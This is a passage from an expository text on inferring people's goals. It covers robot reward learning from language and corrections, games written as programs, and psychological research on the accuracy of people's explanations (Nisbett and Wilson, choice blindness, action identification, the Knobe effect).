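ΔΦ is the change that the nudge made to the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model infers from the words. σ² is large when the words are unclear about the feature. Λ is large when the words don't concern the feature, which keeps the feature's weight close to its old value.

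Suppose the nudge raises both distances by 1. If the driver says nothing and Λ = 1, both weights rise by 1. If the driver adds "Stay away from the cones!", suppose that μ = 2, σ² = 0.1 and Λ = 1 for the cone, so its weight rises by 2.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.9. For the lane, suppose that μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100, so its weight rises by only 10 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.01.

In simulations, words alone did about as well as words and nudges together. With a simulated robot arm, the error in the weights was 0.102 for nudges alone, 0.043 for words alone and 0.044 for both. But the words-alone version still used some information from the nudge, since the language model received a description of what the nudge had changed.

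In a driving study with 15 non-experts, the combination had significantly lower error than either source alone. These drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't name any feature in the reward function. In such cases the learner relied more on their steering.

A demonstration can also clarify a vague instruction. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a person who guides a robot arm carrying a mug and says only "Stay away". They give a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". The model then marks which parts of the state matter for that instruction, and training penalizes reward functions whose scores change when the other parts change.

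The completed instructions included the correct one 76 percent of the time. Across a wider set of simulated preferences with clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used language without marking what mattered. A wrong mark could hide something important, so Hwang and colleagues penalize attention to the unmarked parts instead of deleting them. Deleting them worked poorly when the language model made mistakes.

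When a person's words and movements still fit several goals, a robot can ask about them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cook who wants a quick Italian dinner and has put pasta in the pot. The robot asks "Do you want red or white sauce?" only if it estimates that the answer will be worth the interruption. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a robot that instead names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person for new demonstrations.

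In the driving study and in Hwang and colleagues' experiments with a real robot, the researchers told people which behavior or preference to teach. This gave the researchers a correct answer to check the learner's against, as assigning the task did in the studies of people reaching for a bottle. But because of this, the experiments don't test how well people can state their own goals.

### Goals written as programs

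People's own goals can be much more elaborate than avoiding a cone. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a grocery store's parking lot. (This is the cognitive scientist Guy Davidson, not the philosopher of action.) Parking in a particular space brings Wild closer to his goal only if he hasn't parked there before.

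Researchers asked people to invent one-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each description by hand into a program. Each program takes a trajectory and returns a score, as a reward function does, but it can include conditions such as "then" and "until". One game awards points for throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Like the automaton for Nora's promise, its program can score the same final arrangement differently depending on how it came about.

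The programs show what sorts of goals people tend to invent. Players threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. Of the 126 kinds of program component, the five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. A learner could use these regularities as a prior, expecting familiar parts in new combinations.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether they had captured what makes a game seem human. They trained a scoring function to prefer the real games to damaged copies, then searched for new programs with high scores. One hundred people made 892 evaluations of a mixture of real and generated games. Generated games similar in type to a real game did as well as the real ones on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. Generated games of a type that no participant had invented seemed less human and were less fun to watch.

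This is good evidence that short programs can express many of the goals people describe. It doesn't show that a learner could recover the program from behavior, because the raters judged games and nobody had to infer a game from a player's movements. If a child throws a ball from the rug into a bin, the rug may matter in her game or she may just happen to be standing there, and she could settle this by explaining the rules.

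### The stockings on the right

All of this work assumes that people's reports of their goals are at least fairly accurate. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, they work out what would plausibly cause a person to do it, much as an observer would, so their answer is right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

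In their best-known study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly all the shoppers said it had not.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the word pairs might have influenced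 them, about a third agreed.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Students who had read a passage from a novel thought that a description of a baby's messy crib had increased the passage's emotional impact, though readers of a version without the description found it just as moving. Students who had read only the shorter version predicted that the description would have the same effect. This supports the idea that both groups were using a general theory about what moves readers.

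Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said she thought of Tide because her mother used it may have named a real cause, since the word pair could have helped bring Tide to mind without being enough by itself. The studies don't show that people can never report their mental processes accurately.

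In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that a reanalysis of a related experiment showed people had some access to these processes. Another problem is that a shopper sees only one arrangement of stockings. To know that position affected her choice, she would have to know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement, which only the experimenters tested.

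Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and how researchers ask. People can often say what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but when asked later why they did something, they may fill gaps with guesses. This argument is convincing for tasks with several steps, such as planning a route, but it gives less reason to trust an explanation of a choice that took two seconds.

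### The wrong photograph

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify some false explanations in individual people. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

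Participants noticed the switch immediately on 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Even counting people who said only afterwards that something had been wrong, they detected no more than 26 percent of the switches. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of switched and unswitched photographs. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. When they later described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had noticed nothing, 84 percent thought they would have noticed the switch.

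Some explanations could not have been true. A person who had chosen a blond woman, but was then handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said that he had chosen her because she smiled. Most could have applied to either face, so they do not show whether the speaker was remembering a reason or inventing one.

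People also miss switches of jam and tea, which suggests that they don't miss switched faces simply because strangers' faces matter too little to keep track of. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a similar experiment at a market, in which shoppers tasted or smelled their chosen product again before explaining the choice. They detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that the effect remains when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

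The experiments also rely on participants' trust. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have noticed the switches if they had been asked to look for them, but people seldom need to check whether a photograph has changed while being passed across a table. Participants had little at stake in choosing one face or jam over another, so we can't infer from the results how often Ruth would be wrong about why she is carrying a ladder through town.

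### Must a reason be a report of a cause?

A philosopher who follows Anscombe can reply that these experiments test the wrong kind of knowledge. Anscombe distinguished a person's reason for acting from a *mental cause*. If martial music excites a man and makes him pace, the music causes his pacing but isn't his reason for it. When an agent says what she is doing and what for, she is drawing on practical knowledge rather than reporting which of the many influences on her was the strongest.

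This answers much of the stockings study. The shopper was trying to pick the best pair. The position of the stockings may explain why one pair struck her as the best, but it was never her reason, so she wasn't wrong to leave it out. If she said the pair had a finer knit, she may have been right about her reason even though she was wrong about the stockings. Oedipus also acted on a false belief about the man in front of him. The shopper's explanation would be false only if she hadn't thought of the knit until someone asked her, and the study can't show when she thought of it.

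The reply works less well for the photographs. The experiment doesn't challenge the participant's knowledge of which face he is pointing at when he chooses the blond woman. Two seconds later, though, he is holding a different photograph and explaining a past choice from the evidence in front of him, like the detective with his list. Anscombe's question "Why?" also applies to what someone did a moment ago, and we normally expect an honest agent to answer it correctly. Dark hair cannot have been his reason for choosing a blond woman, whether or not reasons are causes.

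Davidson's challenge also remains. If Larry says he went to Gus for a haircut, but he would have gone for the cream soda anyway, something must make his answer true or false. An account of practical knowledge explains why he can usually answer without studying himself, but it doesn't guarantee that he names the reason he acted on when he had two.

A learner should therefore trust some answers more than others. "I'm taking the ladder to Sam's" describes what Ruth is doing now and what she will do next, and she can make it true by continuing. "I'd have gone even if the gutters had been clean" is a prediction about herself, and the learner would do better to see what she does when they are clean. If Ruth would give the most respectable reason whatever her goal, her words are equally probable under each goal, so the learner's formula already gives them no weight.

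Asking people why they acted may also change how they answer later questions. Johansson and colleagues mention further work in which receiving the wrong photograph affected people's later preferences. A reason that someone invents could later become one that he acts on.

### Pressing a bell or visiting a friend

Even an honest person may describe the same act differently from one minute to the next. In *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987), the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner proposed a theory of *action identification* to explain why. A woman on a doorstep may think of herself as pressing a bell or as visiting a friend. According to the theory, one description guides her at any moment. When she can act successfully under more than one, she tends to move to the wider one. When she can't keep going under that description, she moves to a narrower one.

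A woman ringing a friend's doorbell thinks of what she is doing as visiting a friend. If the bell sticks, she thinks of it as pressing a bell, and perhaps wiggling a button, until it rings and her attention returns to the visit. In one experiment, people drank coffee from either ordinary cups or heavy, awkward ones. Those with the awkward cups were more likely to describe what they were doing as physical movements, such as lifting a cup to their lips.

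Vallacher and Wegner also found that people differ in the level at which they usually prefer to describe actions. In their 1989 questionnaire, people choose between two descriptions of each of 25 everyday acts. For pushing a doorbell, for example, the choices are "moving a finger" and "seeing if someone's home".

In one sense, Anscombe had already said that there is no single description to recover, since the man at the pump intends his action under several at once. A woman struggling with a bell can still say why she is pressing it. Her attention has moved to a different point in the series of means and ends, but the series is the same. A learner that hears "pressing a bell" on Monday and "visiting a friend" on Tuesday needn't infer that her goal has changed. It can ask "Why?" to move toward the end and "How?" to move toward the means.

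Cases are harder when the person never settled on a wider description of the act. Vallacher and Wegner hold that people thinking about the details of an act are open to new ideas about its larger meaning, and they report experiments in which such people more readily accepted a description someone suggested. If a learner asks a man struggling with a ladder whether he is doing it to be a good neighbor, he may agree, and he may only then begin to see it that way. An open question is safer because it doesn't supply the answer, although he still has to put something into words.

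### The chairman's two programs

If asking the agent is unreliable, a researcher might ask many observers instead, as the makers of video tests do, but observers have their own bias. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a company chairman who hears that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

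Eighty-two percent of those who read the first version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. His goal and his indifference were the same in both stories.

The result is now known as the *Knobe effect*. In 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 8,000 people in many countries and found an even larger difference. But the effect may not be universal. In 2017, Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat compared eight cultures and found that it varied, and that it was reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu.

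Knobe proposed that moral judgment is part of how people decide whether an act is intentional. Others think people say "intentionally" to make clear that the chairman is to blame. In 2008, Edouard Machery offered a third explanation, that people count harms as costs the agent accepts to get what he wants. He described a man who orders a large drink without caring that it comes in a special cup, or that it costs a dollar more than usual. About 95 percent of people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45 percent said he got the cup intentionally. Paying a dollar isn't immoral, so blame can't be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute in the chairman's case.

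When people label videos, the choice of question matters. In a later study, Knobe found that most people did not think harming the environment was the chairman's *intention*, even though most say he harmed it intentionally. An annotator who marks the harm as "intentional" may therefore be giving an ordinary and defensible answer about responsibility. A learner that treats the label as a goal will predict that the chairman would reject a cleaner program with slightly higher profits, though he would accept it.
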